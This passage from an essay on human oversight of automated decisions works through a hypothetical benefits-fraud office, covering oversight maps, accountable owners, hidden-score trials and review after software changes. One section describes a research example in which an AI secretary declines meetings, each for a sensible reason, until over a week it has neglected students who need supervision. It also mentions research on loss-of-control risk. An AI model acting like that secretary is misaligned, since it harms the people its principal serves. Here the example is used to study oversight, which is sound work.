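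| The limit of 400 reviews | The director, through the budget | Caseworkers, when they run out of time |
| "Suspend" and "clear" as the only buttons | The software supplier | Caseworkers |

In every row, the person who can make the change is not the first to notice the problem. The office could easily close one of these gaps by having caseworkers send every mistaken match to the data manager.

The template from Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, could help the office draw its map. It covers what information each overseer receives and how they can act on it, from the person who corrects single cases to the one who enforces the rules.

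In their hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager receives warnings about poor sound or transcription, a technician watches for shifts in particular groups' scores, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is unfair. The hiring manager can ignore a score, but only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring tool. Small teams of the researchers filled in the template themselves, so the exercise shows that the template can prompt useful questions, but not that it reduces harm. They also acknowledge that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

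The office's map would be vague about anything outside the office. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far an organisation can see along its supply chain. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a language model. Several companies may add their own, and each can see only what it wrote. If the benefits office used such a model, a supplier could change the model's behaviour without anyone in the office knowing. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented relatively few of these supply-chain relationships.

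A map shows how the process normally runs, so the office would also need records of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable chain from source data to effect, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. If the benefits office recorded its own handoffs this way, an investigator could see that the wages entered the claimant's file through the merging tool, not through her claim form. Keeping these records would require storage and staff time, and holding more data about claimants would increase the privacy risk.

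The map must name whoever can change the ranking, but it can leave out the formula, which suppliers may consider a trade secret. An auditor could examine the formula in confidence. British financial regulation offers a precedent. Firms that outsource work must ensure that suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and allow access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these duties encouraged suppliers to offer special contract terms for financial firms. A single benefits office might lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but a rule covering every benefits office would give suppliers a reason to offer them.

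The office may not want a map either. Reed and colleagues warn that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the organisation, which may therefore prefer not to know. A rule could counter this by making the lack of a map a breach in itself, which an inspector could prove as easily as a missing test result.

### An owner who can stop the process

Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses AI primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew and could prevent. Britain's financial regulator already makes certain senior managers personally responsible for outcomes. In the benefits office, primary responsibility would naturally fall to the director, who can pause suspensions and hire more caseworkers. The data manager would have a separate duty to correct bad matches, the contractor to explain the ranking,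 and the supervisor to report that 340 names are too many to check in an hour.

If the director had to decide each month whether the process was fit to run, they would need to see the appeal results and would learn about the mixed-up records. If the suspended claims were worth £500 each on average, pausing one month's batch would mean paying out £170,000, though some of that money would go to people who were entitled to it, and the office could try to recover the rest.

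The owner could become a scapegoat, or a moral crumple zone higher up the organisation. But at present, blame often falls on people lower down. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. He had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the investigators. Naming an owner would make that choice harder to overlook.

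Ownership is fair only if it comes with real control. If the contractor secretly changed the ranking, they should answer for the secrecy. The director should answer for ignoring a warning or never arranging to receive one.

The director should set conditions for stopping in advance, such as a failed spot check by the supervisor, rather than simply become the third person to sign each batch. In *k*-oversight terms, a third signer would add one more person who could prevent every wrongful suspension, but nobody would have read any more files.

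### Instructions for AI agents

Stopping conditions matter even more when an AI agent carries out many small actions by itself. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking every action removes the benefit of using an agent, but checking only the overall results may reveal a problem too late. In their example, a research leader's AI secretary declines meetings, each for a good reason, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision.

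They propose that the person in charge, called the principal, write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may do, which values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must ask a human. The principal then inspects patterns in the agent's work and revises the agenda. For example, after seeing the week's refusals, the research leader might add that student supervision normally takes priority over interviews.

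The principal owes an explanation for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish owing an explanation from deserving blame. If the supplier's software failed to follow a sound agenda, the supplier may owe a full explanation too, and neither party's explanation reduces what the other owes.

Baum and colleagues limit the account to a single principal because of its theory of responsibility. An agent could technically work under several people, but the agenda's authority comes from the commitments of one person's role, and that person answers for it. With several principals, responsibility spreads across all their relationships with the agents and across the agents' dealings with each other. They leave that problem, and cases where the principal is an institution, for later work.

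Several people are in charge of the benefits office, so the account does not directly cover it. The director may want to save money by having an agent refer only the most doubtful claims to a human, while the supervisor may want it to refer every claim with conflicting records. The account has no method for choosing between these preferences or for determining who is responsible for a compromise.

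The office could still use the idea for a smaller job with one person in charge. The data manager could tell an agent to collect wage records, never to match people by name alone, and to refer conflicting dates of birth to a caseworker. In monthly inspections, the manager might find that the agent kept referring people who had recently changed their names. The manager would have to make time for these inspections, since Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and logs can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues would postpone a high-risk use if nobody could oversee the agent properly.

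### Hidden scores and unread files

The office could build a regular trial into its normal work. Each month, caseworkers would review the top 380 claims and 20 chosen at random from the rest. The screen would hide the scores of those 20 and of 40 chosen at random from the top 380. Caseworkers would know that the tool had not selected a third of these 60 files. Otherwise they could treat a file's presence in the pile as evidence of fraud.

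If the earlier audit was right, caseworkers would suspend about 20 of the 40 highly ranked claims whose scores were hidden, compared with 34 if they could see the scores. An investigator would then have to establish the facts in some files from each group to find out whether showing the scores did more good than harm.

The random files would show what the queue misses. If 2% of unread claims were fraudulent, the office would expect to find about five in a year's sample of 240. If it found none, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1.25%, or roughly 120 claims a month. The office would still learn little from a sample this small about rare errors or small groups of claimants.

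The trial needs no extra reviews, but 20 claims that would have made the top 400 would go unread. At the usual rate, the office would miss about 17 suspensions a month, some of them justified. Some honest people would face a check by chance, so caseworkers should ask for missing documents before stopping any money.

Claimants might reasonably object that chance would determine whether a caseworker saw their score. The child protection trial in *Better Together* also used chance this way, so there is a precedent even where the stakes are high. Hiding a score is easier to defend than showing a false one, and the office could end the trial early if either group of claimants was clearly doing worse.

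### Review after a change

Trial results may no longer be valid after a component changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, requires safeguards to match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The same principle should apply when the office cuts staff, redesigns a screen or changes what happens to unread files.

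Fully reviewing every small change would waste time. To check a software update, the office could keep one month's 10,000 claims and run them through the old and new versions. A short note might be enough if the update replaced five names in the top 400, but if it replaced 240, the office should repeat its trials before using the new version. The office would need to test a new screen with caseworkers and closed files, because rerunning the software cannot show how people will respond to different buttons. A switch to suspension by default would need a full review even if the software stayed the same.

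Reviews can also delay improvements. The office should not have to wait two months for approval to introduce a rule that compares dates of birth while the old rule keeps stopping the wrong people's money. It could make urgent corrections that protect payments immediately, then review them within a month.

The office would also need a yearly review, because people's habits can change without any update. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms can shift over time. The office should compare each new version with the last one it fully reviewed, not just with the previous month's. Otherwise, twelve monthly updates that each replaced ten of the top 400 files could change as many as 120 of them in a year, without any single update looking large enough to examine.
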